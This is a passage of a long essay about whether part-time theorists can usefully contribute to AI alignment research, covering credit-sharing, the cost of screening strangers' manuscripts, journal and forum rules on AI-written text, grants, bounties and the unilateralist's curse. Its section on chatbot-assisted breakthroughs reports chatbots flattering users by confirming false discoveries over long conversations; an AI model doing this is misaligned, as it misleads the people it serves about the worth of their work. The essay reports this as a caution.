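All these estimates credit work to individuals, but theorists often build on each other's ideas. Davidad, who received a prize from the Alignment Research Center for work on eliciting latent knowledge, estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested giving Viteri 25% of the prize money.

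Viteri's share of the credit is a quarter rather than a half because Davidad used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. Each person's share is the average of what they add when they join the project, taken over every possible order of joining. If the chance of getting the idea with both people involved is set to 1, Davidad alone is worth 0.5, and Viteri's comment alone is worth 0, since nobody would have turned it into the winning idea. Viteri therefore adds 0 when joining first and 0.5 when joining second, which averages to 0.25.

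| Order of arrival | Viteri adds | Davidad adds |
|---|---|---|
| Davidad, then Viteri | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Viteri, then Davidad | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Counterfactual impact gives different numbers. Without Davidad there would be no idea, so his impact is 1. Without Viteri the chance of the idea would fall by half, so Viteri's impact is 0.5. These add up to 1.5 ideas, though there was only one. Shapley values always add up to the actual total, so they are better for splitting a prize or adding up what a whole field has achieved.

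Counterfactual impact is still the better guide for deciding what to do. If Viteri had been deciding whether to write the comment, knowing that Davidad would read it, the relevant figure would have been the full 0.5. A part-time theorist who writes useful comments or lemmas for others may therefore have more impact than their fair share of the credit.

### Tiny probabilities and invented inputs

Multiplied together, Hazem's original inputs give one researcher roughly a 2 in 100 million chance of averting a catastrophe. The expected benefit looks large only because about 90 billion present and future people are at stake. Many people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous benefit, because such arguments could justify almost any project.

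One reply is that the total risk is not tiny. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that heavy spending to reduce it can be worthwhile. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. In Jones's main calculation, which gives future generations no value, the United States should spend 15.8% of its national income on reducing the risk. Giving them a modest value raises the amount substantially. One person's share of a large joint effort is small because many others contribute, as with a vote, but that alone doesn't make it worthless.

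This defends spending on the field as a whole better than it defends a particular theorist. Jones also has to assume how effective the spending is. His baseline is that spending a full year's national income would remove half of the avoidable risk, and he tries values from 0% to 99%. A theorist who hopes for a decisive idea cannot rely on the comparison with voting, because the combined effect of many such theorists may not be large. Looking for a gap in a published proof, by contrast, does not depend on a tiny probability of success.

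The invented inputs are a more serious problem. Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should not take such estimates literally, and should adjust them heavily towards what they expected beforehand. Suppose projects typically differ in value by a factor of about 10, estimates are typically wrong by a factor of about 100, and someone calculates that a project is 1,000 times as good as usual. If both spreads are bell curves on a base-10 logarithmic scale, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the logarithm of the estimate should get a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, so the best guess is 10 to the power of 3/5, or about 4 times as good as usual.

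CAIS argues that explicit models help people reason about decisions and find where they disagree. Someone who decides by intuition also has to guess how likely the work is to be useful, but nobody else can inspect that guess. Comparisons between programmes can also depend less on a model's assumptions than the total values do. For example, changing the discount rate greatly alters the value CAIS assigns to each programme for professionals, but not how the programmes rank.

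An evening theorist can replace some of the guessed inputs with evidence. They can record how many hours they spend reading, ask the likely users of a result whether they need it, and check after a year whether anyone used it. If they spent 350 of the 480 hours keeping up with the field, or if nobody needed the result, they have a good reason to change projects, whatever the chance of a decisive idea.

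## How anyone can tell whether the work is good

The estimates above assume that funded theorists spend 20 hours a year checking an evening theorist's work. They have to judge whether the argument is correct, whether its assumptions fit real AI systems, and whether the result matters. Work can easily pass one of these tests and fail another.

For the cat probe, algebra settled whether the argument against contrast-consistent search was correct, and Farquhar and colleagues tested experimentally whether the problem arose in real models. Whether the result matters depends on whether anyone was going to rely on the method and whether reading the truth from a model's internal activations is a sensible approach to alignment. Researchers disagree about that, and neither the algebra nor the experiments will settle it.

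### Why theory gets little feedback

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how other people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people can run experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, neither helps much, and people can only think about the work and argue. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it is not conceptual research in this sense because it made testable predictions.

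Carlsmith puts much of alignment theory in the conceptual group, including the original proposals for debate, the work on eliciting latent knowledge, and MIRI's attempt to formalise reasoning about unproved mathematical facts (logical induction). Logical induction consists largely of theorems, but it belongs in this group because a proof cannot establish that a betting market is the right model of good reasoning, or that a safe AI system would need such a model.

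Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of evaluating conceptual research, and disagreements in philosophy can last indefinitely. Still, philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers. Some conceptual work also becomes testable later, as ideas about AI systems that deceive their trainers have. But later tests are little help to a part-time theorist who needs to know this year whether to continue.

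In the forum discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Byrnes said that in the sciences, some people work out the answer early from indirect evidence, then gather more until the doubters have to give in, as happened with plate tectonics. In his view, philosophy lacks this check, so bad ideas survive, and people who hold them can rise to senior posts and hire others like themselves. If alignment theory resembles philosophy in this respect, a job at a respected institute is weaker evidence of good judgement than a job in a physics department.

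Wentworth objected that normal science also depends on conceptual work. He had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. He thought one team had unknowingly measured something else, apparently how quickly the chemicals leave the gap between cells. Carlsmith replied that someone has to think of this explanation, but experiments can then test it. There may be no experiment that can test a theorem about ideal agents.

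Even where experiments are possible, they measure alignment only indirectly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that researchers have to use stand-ins such as honesty tests, and may not notice if they misjudge what the results imply about alignment.

### When experts agree

Wentworth and Hubinger guessed that they would rank grant applications differently but agree on which deserved any money. Wentworth expected both of them to accept work based on views they thought were probably wrong but still plausible. They were speculating in a single conversation, and Wentworth did not generally assess applications himself.

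Agreement like this is weak evidence that experts can identify the best work. Suppose two assessors each fund 90 of the same 100 applications. If their rankings were unrelated, they would still both fund about 81 of them. If each could fund only eight, close to the success rate in UK AISI's Alignment Project, they would have fewer than one choice in common on average. Real assessors' rankings are surely somewhat related, but when few applications can be funded, an applicant's chances depend much more on who reads the application.

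### The cost of reading strangers' work

Suppose 100 unknown authors each send an expert a manuscript, and two of these contain a good idea, meaning one that is correct, fits real systems and matters. The expert spends an hour on each manuscript, passing 70% of the good ones and 10% of the others. The expert then spends ten hours checking each manuscript that passed, and this check is always right.

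- The first readings take 100 hours.
- On average, 1.4 good manuscripts and 9.8 others get through, so the full checks take 112 hours.
- The expert spends 212 hours in total and finds 1.4 good ideas, or about 151 hours for each.

In general, let p be the share of manuscripts that are good, t the hours for a first reading and c the hours for a full check. Let s be the chance that a good manuscript gets through the first reading, and f the chance that a poor one does. The cost in hours per good idea found is:

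H = (t + c × (ps + (1 − p)f)) / (ps)

| Share of manuscripts that are good | Expert hours per good idea found |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 23 |
| 1 in 20 | 66 |
| 1 in 50 | 151 |
| 1 in 100 | 294 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,437 |

The inputs are guesses, and nobody seems to have measured what share of manuscripts in alignment theory are good. About one in six contest entries won a prize, but those entrants knew which question to answer, so the share of good work among unsolicited manuscripts is probably lower.

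Reading strangers' work is worthwhile if a good idea saves the field more hours than it takes to find. If a typical good idea saves 480 hours, or three months of one person's full-time work, at least 1 manuscript in 165 has to be good. If it saves only 40 hours, at least 1 in 11 has to be good. If fewer are good, an expert with equally useful work to do is right to ignore unknown authors, even if the expert wants to find good ideas.

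If a decisive idea were worth 100,000 hours, reading manuscripts would be worth the time even if only 1 in 35,000 contained one. But finding one would then take about 100,000 hours, or 52 years of full-time reading. This calculation still assumes a 70% chance of recognising a good idea, but an idea that changes how people pose the whole problem may be the easiest kind to misjudge in an hour.

Individual experts also have less incentive to read the work than would be best for the field, because they spend the time while the benefit goes to whoever uses the idea.

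### What the field loses by ignoring them

If 1,000 strangers send manuscripts and 1 in 50 is good, an expert who refuses to read any of them saves 2,120 hours but misses 14 good ideas they would have found. The expert also can't tell whether the share of good manuscripts is changing. Reading a random 100 each year would help, but if the share stayed at 1 in 50, the expert would still have about a one in four chance of finding nothing good in a given year.

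Cohen (2026), the director of the social science repository SocArXiv, describes a similar policy based on topic instead of author. For about three months from November 2025, SocArXiv turned away papers about AI models and theories about the future of AI, regardless of quality. It did this to ease the pressure on its moderators and give itself time to write new rules. It still accepted some empirical studies of AI in society.

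Experts usually look at where a manuscript came from. Carlsmith points out that someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can either work through its claims or consider the authors' reputation and the review process behind it. Carlsmith is discussing AI researchers, but the distinction also explains why unknown people are hard to evaluate. A reader knows almost nothing about how a stranger's manuscript came about, and so has to judge it entirely on the text.

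### Evidence that funders can recognise

Would-be researchers complain that this leaves them stuck. One, a programmer with a full-time remote job and a computer science degree, wrote that anyone offering a grant or job first wants evidence of ability that is easy to assess. The usual advice is to publish ideas online, but the programmer feared that their best ideas might also help companies build more powerful AI. The programmer thought their strengths were learning quickly and generating ideas, which no standard test measures. They were also tired after work, and writing clearly enough to be useful took effort.

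Another forum writer, concerned with AI governance, thinks funders tend to ask whether they can verify someone through channels they already trust, when they should assess the value of the person's work directly. Direct assessment is reasonable to ask for with a short policy paper, but for theory it takes the effort shown in the table.

The complaint is partly right. A degree or a previous grant is weak evidence of whether someone can find a new way to pose a problem, and people with unusual ideas have fewer such credentials. But a funder cannot tell an applicant with unmeasured talent from one who only believes they have it. The barrier is not absolute, and the programmer also drew hope from someone who went very quickly from making independent games to running a grant-funded alignment nonprofit.

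Fear of helping AI companies is a better reason to withhold a training method than to withhold most impossibility proofs, and showing an idea privately to one established researcher avoids some of the danger. Wentworth suggested another partial solution to the reader who was planning eight weeks of research before applying for a grant. He said that writing up the process mattered more than writing up the results, and would make a funder much less likely to reject the application wrongly. An account of abandoned approaches can show a funder that the researcher has good judgement, even if the project produced no theorem.

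### AI-written submissions

Carlsmith notes that a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi is evidence only if the suspect could not easily have made it up. Fluent prose and tidy notation used to be similar evidence that an author had spent months on a manuscript, but a chatbot can now produce both in minutes.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv, the main site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, has limited each person to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limits a stopgap while the site decides how to handle authors who use advanced AI. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

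According to Gault (2026), the site reported an increase in narrow papers, single studies split into several papers, and dense AI-written papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors was taking up far too much of the volunteer moderators' time. This could delay other people's good papers by days or weeks.

If an expert's pile of manuscripts doubled in the same way but held no more good ideas, the share with a good idea would fall from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100, and the time needed to find each one would rise from 151 hours to 294.

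The limit hardly matters to a part-time theorist, for whom two papers a year would be good output, and it may help by shortening the queue. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that the amount of science on record now depends on how much moderators can read instead of how much science people do. Both objections apply mainly to people who work much faster than a part-time theorist.

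Other recent rules are more of an obstacle. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, as Gault reports, and someone who works alone may not know anyone to ask. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension for leaving unchecked AI output in a paper, such as references to papers that don't exist, though a careful author can avoid that. In computer science, the site also no longer takes review articles or position papers that have not passed peer review elsewhere. The Decoder explains that the site never officially accepted these, but moderators used to let them in at their discretion. A conceptual essay on alignment with no theorem or experiment could easily look like a position paper.

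LessWrong, where much of alignment theory appears, has also tightened its rules. Its first policy, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), asked people who used AI as a writing assistant to spend at least a minute on every 50 words (40 minutes for a 2,000-word post) and to vouch for the result. A moderator in the discussion said that AI text had become much harder to spot in the previous month or two.

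LessWrong's current rules, in *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy*, require authors to put AI-written text in labelled blocks. Software rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, and first-time users may include almost no AI text. The moderators' main reason is that a post should tell readers what its author believes. An author who is asked why they are so confident of a claim may have to admit that a chatbot wrote the sentence and that they are not confident of it.

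Authors may still use AI to research and develop an argument, as long as they write the words themselves. Several forum users object that someone can put a chatbot's bad reasoning into their own words. They are right that the rule doesn't test whether an argument is sound, but it does protect readers' time by making bad arguments slower to produce.

The strictest rules apply to newcomers, so they are hardest for outsiders who write poorly or have little time to write. The site does let people who aren't fluent in English write in their own language and have an AI model translate the text word for word.

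### Breakthroughs reached with a chatbot

In September 2025, the LessWrong post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* warned that many more people had been fooled into thinking they had made a discovery with a chatbot than had made one. In a typical case, the person has never published in the field, and experts have not answered their messages. The chatbot has confirmed the breakthrough over a long conversation, and the idea combines several subjects using new terminology.

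The post recommends giving the work to a different model with its memory turned off, without revealing who wrote it, and deciding beforehand how much to trust the answer. People should not take the criticism back to the original chatbot, which may talk them out of it. They should then find and test a specific prediction that could turn out false. The post concedes that this step doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics, where people need some other source of feedback. Much of alignment theory has the same problem.

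A commenter thought these requirements were too rigid, since plenty of good science involves no new experiment. They would instead ask whether the person knows the state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. Those are better questions for a theorist, but it takes an expert to answer them.

One reader had used AI only to organise their reasoning about a theory in the style of early cybernetics, and had half-convinced themselves that the warning did not apply to them. They found hardly anyone willing to discuss the theory, and the experts they wrote to never replied, so nobody had told them whether it was any good. The reader supposed that these experts were receiving a lot of nonsense that looked just like it.

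AI models have improved greatly since that warning, and Lorell's machine-checked proof about natural latents shows that work done with them can be sound. The warning now matters less for claims a computer can check, but it still applies to a new framing for alignment, where a chatbot's praise may be the only evaluation the author has.

### What could make screening cheaper

Machine-checked proofs remove nearly all doubt about correctness once a reader has confirmed that the formal statement means what the author intended, but they don't show whether the theorem matters. Suppose an expert spends six of the ten hours of a full check on correctness. If every manuscript came with a machine-checked proof, the expert time needed to find a good idea would fall from 151 hours to 103. Most of the remaining time would go on first readings to see whether a manuscript is worth pursuing.

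Making proofs easier to produce could worsen this part of the problem. *Mathematics in the age of AI*, by the mathematician Terence Tao, considers what would happen if people used AI to produce huge numbers of proofs that nobody read or understood. According to a summary in *LLM research*, mathematicians would then have solved many problems without any benefit to their community.

Short claims that a reader can refute save much more time. If a first reading takes 15 minutes and a full check takes an hour, the reading time per good idea falls from 151 hours to 26, even though only 1 manuscript in 50 is good. Snyder's four-action table, which proves that two shutdown requirements conflict, is an example. An author can often make a paper similarly quick to check by stating the main claim and its most doubtful assumption in the first paragraph. But asking for work that can be checked this quickly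 favours counterexamples over new framings, which readers usually cannot refute in an hour.

A record of good comments helps a reader judge the author before opening the manuscript. If 1 in 10 manuscripts by people with such a record is good, instead of 1 in 50, the expert spends 37 hours per good idea. A commenter on the chatbot warning advised outsiders to show researchers one or two brief results and ask what to do next, because relationships grow out of many small exchanges. This suits someone who can only work for short periods in the evening, and it tests judgement as well as correctness. But building a record takes months, and AI has made thoughtful-looking comments easy to produce. Another forum popular with alignment researchers bans people who use AI to write replies to build a reputation. Popularity is also a poor measure of quality where most readers share the same preferences.

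Prize contests pay judges to read work they would otherwise ignore, and entries that answer the same question are easier to compare. The organisers have already decided that the question matters, so judges mainly have to assess whether an entry is correct and fits the question. Contests are therefore useful for screening answers, but they are poorly suited to finding someone who thinks the organisers have asked the wrong question.

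Paying researchers after the fact, which Yudkowsky prefers to paying them in advance, lets judges wait to see whether anybody used a result. This is the only one of these remedies that provides real evidence about importance. It also suits part-time theorists whose other income lets them wait for the money. But other researchers have to notice the work before they can use it, so someone still has to read it first. Judges who wait for others to use a result may also reward authors who were already well known.

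A peer-reviewed venue for alignment theory would guarantee an unknown author a few careful readers and give funders something they can easily evaluate. It might also attract outside experts. One of Wentworth's readers knew of respected researchers in another field who stayed out of AI safety because they found it hard to measure progress or develop intuitions about what works. But the reviewers would come from the same small group of theorists, whose time is limited, and their approval is weaker evidence than their criticism. Wentworth can usually verify an AI reviewer's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, but not its claim that nothing is missing. The same problem applies to human reviewers, and few would spend the 20 hours on a manuscript that Gillen and Harwood needed to find the flaw in the natural latents proof.

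## Coordination and absorptive capacity

The number of careful readers is one limit on how much new work alignment theory can use. Such limits are known as absorptive capacity, a term that Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal popularised in a 1990 article. They meant a company's ability to recognise valuable outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially, and they argued that this depends largely on what the staff already know. A company with no chemists, for example, would get little from a chemistry paper even if it were free.

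People in AI safety now use the term more broadly, to mean a field's ability to turn more people or money into useful work. EA Funds, a group of charitable funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism, uses it this way when it argues that the field has too few organisations to spend the donations it expects.

Part-time theorists depend heavily on the field's absorptive capacity, in Cohen and Levinthal's sense, because somebody has to understand a result before using it. When Dai posted his early version of updateless decision theory, only one other person seriously tried to understand it. The field's capacity to employ people hardly matters to part-time theorists, since they need neither a post nor a salary.

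### More applicants than places

In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few newcomers before the mentoring gets worse, so organisations look for people who need almost no supervision, even when they can afford more staff. Some larger organisations had spare capacity but could not hire because of internal headcount limits.

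When hiring, organisations relied most on references from people they already trusted. Having worked with an applicant, or hearing from a respected colleague who had, counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little, since professors praise all their students. These are impressions from interviews, and MATS benefits if donors believe that fellowships are the best way to find good staff.

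Fellowships are bringing newcomers into AI safety very quickly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an April 2026 review of posts about hiring, projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships that year. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to its author's unpublished data, and many take fewer people than they have room for. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

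McAleese's count of technical researchers and its growth rate imply about 127 new jobs a year, or one for every 16 to 20 people finishing a fellowship. This is hard to reconcile with MATS's report that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. MATS probably places people better than most programmes, some people complete several fellowships, and McAleese's count is surely too low. But even with three times as many new jobs, there would be at least five fellows for each.

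Some people who run training programmes think the field gains less from each additional researcher than it used to, especially outside the top 10% of research talent. In April 2026 they argued that the field had more good ideas than people who could organise projects and get governments and companies to act. They offered no measurements, and they were launching a programme to train such organisers. Their claim covers all safety research, most of which is experimental. It may not hold for theory, which fewer than 100 people are paid to work on, even by a generous count.

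People also disagree about whether selection is working. One critic said that by the end of recent MATS programmes, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. A MATS leader replied that participants' technical ability had risen steadily, judging by mentors' ratings, later jobs and a coding test. None of these measures would reliably identify someone with a new way of posing the alignment problem.

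### Who gets the experts' attention

The shortage of posts reduces full-time work's advantage over part-time work, because if sixteen capable people want each job, hiring any one of them changes little. The cost-effectiveness example above assumed that half of a full-time theorist's useful work would not have happened otherwise. If the share were only a tenth, the post would be worth 61 effective hours a year instead of 405, less than three times the evening theorist's 23. The MATS interviews suggest that this applies mainly to junior posts, since organisations struggle to replace senior researchers.

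But evening theorists compete with fellows, job applicants and grant applicants for experts' attention. Suppose each of the 12 full-time theorists in McAleese's strictest count gives two hours a week to outsiders, or 1,152 hours in total over 48 weeks. If evening theorists got all of that time, 57 of them could have 20 hours each. With 45 full-time theorists, 216 could.

If attention is what the field lacks most, it should go where each hour produces the most. On the guesses used earlier, an evening theorist contributes 28 effective hours a year for 20 hours of checking, before subtracting the checkers' time, or 1.4 for each hour of attention. A full-time theorist contributes 430 for 100 hours of supervision, or 4.3 for each hour. An expert with time for only one of them should choose the full-time theorist, unless the evening theorist's results are very quick to check. If checking took five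 hours a year instead of 20, the evening theorist would contribute 5.6 for each hour.

Evening theorists can also add to the time available for reading drafts. If 57 of them each spent two hours a week reading one another's work, they would provide 5,472 hours a year, almost five times what the 12 professionals provide in this example. They would be better at finding mistakes in proofs than at judging which results matter, but a draft that has passed this check wastes less of an expert's time.

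The emphasis on references is a bigger obstacle, because someone who works alone has no colleagues at an organisation who can provide one. Interviewees told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Someone who has proved two theorems alone has given good evidence of independence, but it helps them only if a researcher whom employers trust has read the work.

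Organisations currently prefer people who can quickly carry out experiments on an existing agenda, but most of the technical organisations interviewed expect people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. One reader asked MATS Research how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up, and learned that nobody had formally checked. A part-time theorist therefore can't count on jobs opening up for people who create new lines of research.

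### Where small grants come from

In August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced the end of one of the field's main sources of small grants. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. Many people and organisations got their first grant from it.

Caleb Parikh, the outgoing manager, gave several reasons for leaving. Other funders now make many grants of this kind, and the fund's managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmaking gives people the deep knowledge they need to back promising ideas that others overlook. Parikh sees finding and acting on such ideas as a bigger bottleneck than the time available to evaluate applications.

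The remaining reason directly concerns independent researchers. Some of the grants that most excited Parikh, including grants to individuals rather than organisations, created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh had begun to rule out applications with the Centre's constraints in mind. Parikh thought the Centre's caution was reasonable but did not want to work under it.

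The Long-Term Future Fund planned to spend about $2.8 million of its remaining money on existing applicants and similar projects, and to give about $0.9 million to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

EA Funds expects most of the new fund's grants to be under $150,000. Individuals can apply at any time, without an introduction. EA Funds bases its case for the fund on a forecast that far more money is coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole. The forecast assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public, and Anthropic has since done so.

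On this view, organisations will be the scarce resource, because a donor's money achieves something only when an organisation can hire people and run projects with it. The field has many courses and fellowships for individuals but much less help for people starting an organisation. EA Funds argues that the number of founders depends partly on how risky it is to try, and that whether a pilot project happens often depends on a first grant of $25,000. It expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest.

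The argument is plausible, but several experienced people in the field think a safety organisation needs at least one founder who knows the subject well. If they are right, the shortage of organisations is partly due to the shortage of senior researchers found in the MATS interviews, and money alone will not fix it.

For a part-time theorist, the size of these grants matters more than the forecast. The $24,000 that a year of evenings cost in the earlier example is well within the new fund's range, but less than half of UK AISI's smallest grant. It is too early to say how many individuals the new fund will support. The fund has promised its first quarterly report by the end of 2026, and the charity adviser Giving What We Can lists it in *Effective Altruism Funds* as a programme not yet evaluated.

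Lightcone Commons, a funding platform from the organisation that runs LessWrong, also accepts individuals. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, expected donors to give about $20 million in the first round, with another round every three months. Evaluators rank the projects they would fund, and donors decide which evaluators to trust and how much. If one donor would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their total giving, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000.

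No evaluator or donor can block another's choice. This should help applicants with unusual ideas, who need one strong supporter more than general approval. If ten evaluators each had an independent 5% chance of backing an application, it would have a 40% chance of finding at least one backer. A panel that required six of the ten to agree would almost never fund it.

The evaluators for the first round included Yudkowsky, Soares and Mowshowitz, who all know alignment theory. But evaluators don't have to read every application, and Habryka suggested that they might spend only 20 to 30 hours on each round after their first. A reader of the closing announcement pointed out that in such a small field, many grants will go to friends and former colleagues of the people recommending them. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* confirms that donors have settled the first round, but finding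 out whether the grants led to useful research will take longer.

Even with more money, funders will still need people to read applications. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that there are a few dozen AI safety grantmakers worldwide. The problem also exists outside AI safety. A general grant programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the programme passed over some good ideas because it could not evaluate them in enough depth.

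### Paying for answers

In late 2025 Boyd Kane, who was about to start a MATS fellowship, proposed a way for the field to use more people without finding more mentors. Researchers would post open questions on a public website, organisations would offer money for answers, and anyone could try to earn it. Kane hoped this would make money the limiting factor instead of people. People in open-source software and computer security already use bounties like this, sometimes to find new staff.

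Outsiders would also learn from a bounty which questions matter. Kane had avoided some questions, fearing they were dead ends for reasons only an insider could see. If Anthropic offered $10,000 for an answer to one of them, a newcomer could be more confident that several months of work on it would not be wasted. Someone who works on theory in the evenings and has no references could try for the bounty on the same terms as everybody else.

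*Industrializing a small field*, an August 2026 forum post, endorses Kane's diagnosis but overstates it by saying that fellowships reject more than 95% of qualified applicants. Kane claimed that they reject more than 95% of all applicants, and that some of the rejected applicants could do useful work.

An experienced MATS mentor doubted that bounties would save much expert time, and expected an hour of mentoring to produce more research than an hour spent on bounties. Experts still have to check the answers, and it is hard to write a question that is both important and precise enough to pay out on. Suppose a bounty takes ten hours to write and attracts 20 answers that each take an hour to judge, while mentoring one fellow takes an hour a week for twelve weeks. The bounty takes 30 hours and the fellow 12, so the bounty has to produce more than two and a half times as much research to be a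 better use of the mentor's time.

Kane suggested paying researchers through a prediction market to reduce the checking needed. The sponsor would bet that no paper on the question would reach a certain number of citations. Researchers with an answer would bet the other way just before publishing, and would collect the sponsor's money if they won. Kane was unsure about the idea, and a reader objected that citations favour people who already have academic contacts and that a year is a long time to wait for feedback. The method would work even less well in agent foundations, where formal citations are rare.

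Another critic pointed out that researchers need money for food and rent while they work. This critic could justify nine months of work on a grant of £40,000 a year with a probable £20,000 bounty at the end. They would find nine unpaid months for a probable £60,000 too risky, because they would get nothing if they failed or someone else solved the problem first. That risk matters much less to someone with another income, so bounties suit part-time theorists better than full-time independents. Bounties suit theory best when a computer can check the answer, as with the error bound for natural latents.

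### When duplicated work is worthwhile

A bounty encourages many people to work on the same question at once, which can be wasteful or sensible depending on how hard the question is. Suppose each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding and a solution is worth V hours of work to the field. The nth attempt makes a difference only if it succeeds and all the earlier ones fail, so its expected value is:

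p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × V

Another attempt is worth making as long as this is more than the attempt costs. If each attempt takes 100 hours, the numbers are:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Attempts worth making if a solution is worth 2,000 hours | If it is worth 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 35 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 2 | 2 |

Duplicating work is very valuable on hard, important problems but adds very little on easy ones. A part-time theorist who wants to prove a routine lemma should first check whether anyone else is proving it. If five people have failed to solve a problem, a sixth attempt may still be a good use of 100 hours.

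This assumes the attempts are independent, however. Suppose everybody tries the same approach, which has a 20% chance of being workable at all, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success if it is. The first attempt still has a 10% chance of success, but the second adds only 5 percentage points and the third 2.5. If a solution is worth 2,000 hours, the second attempt's expected value only just equals the hours it takes, and the third's falls 50 hours short. Sixteen winners of ARC's contest proposed versions of one approach, which is much closer to this example than to the independent attempts in the table.

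Part-time researchers also run a higher risk of being overtaken. A problem that takes 200 hours occupies a part-time theorist for 20 weeks and a full-time theorist for five, so any full-time theorist who starts on it within the first 15 weeks will finish first. If there is a 2% chance each week that one does, the part-time theorist has about a one in four chance of being overtaken. Announcing the project at the start would help, because others could then choose a different problem or offer to join. But an announcement from a stranger may not deter anyone, and a theorist who announces many projects and finishes few makes coordination harder.

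### Results that reach nobody

People also duplicate work when they do not know somebody has already done it. *Industrializing a small field* uses the American atomic bomb project as an example of important reports that initially had no effect. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent their findings to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee on uranium. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States that August to ask why nobody had responded, and found that Briggs had locked the reports in a safe without showing them to the committee.

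Those scientists were well known and had official channels, yet they still needed a personal visit. A theorist who posts a counterexample on a little-read blog can expect much less attention. They can improve their chances in a few minutes by commenting on the post that made the original claim, where later readers will look, or by writing to the two or three people whose current work relies on it. A short note identifying the step where an approach failed would also help people in Kane's position, who suspect a dead end but can't see one.

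### The unilateralist's curse

Some results are better kept private. A theory of how neural networks learn could help people train them safely, but it could also help companies build more powerful systems sooner. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what they called the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the action happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea, and the person most likely to act is the one who most overestimates its benefits.

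Suppose publishing an idea would do more harm than good, and everyone who has the idea has an independent 10% chance of misjudging this.

| People who have the idea | Chance that at least one publishes it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |

As with an unusual grant application that needs only one supporter, good ideas that most people underrate can go ahead, but so can harmful ones that most people would have stopped.

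Nuclear physics has a real case of one group overriding another's caution. In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked physicists to keep results about nuclear chain reactions secret, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. Within days of the group's April paper, German physicists wrote to their government about the possible uses of nuclear energy.

Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to the others' judgement as well as their own. If a theorist with a 10% chance of error asks two equally reliable people and follows the majority, the chance of error falls to 2.8%. The benefit is smaller if all three learned the subject from the same forums and share the same assumptions. Employees usually have colleagues to ask, but a part-time independent theorist has to find people, which takes up more of the experts' time.

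Too much caution causes the opposite problem. If publishing an idea would do good, but each of ten people can veto it and has a 10% chance of misjudging it, there is a 65% chance that someone blocks it. A majority vote avoids both mistakes better than letting any one person publish or block the idea.

Most impossibility proofs carry little of this danger, but theories of learning and methods that make a system better at pursuing goals deserve more care. A theorist can often publish only the negative results from such work, for example a proof that an existing safety method fails.

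### Uncoordinated work as a set of different bets

Too much coordination would also be risky, because a field that agreed on a few approaches might be wrong about all of them. In the shared-approach example, a third attempt adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of solving the problem. An unrelated approach with only a 5% chance of success adds about 4.3 points, although it looks half as promising as the shared approach did at the start. A theorist working alone can therefore be more useful with a weaker idea than with a better one that others are already pursuing.

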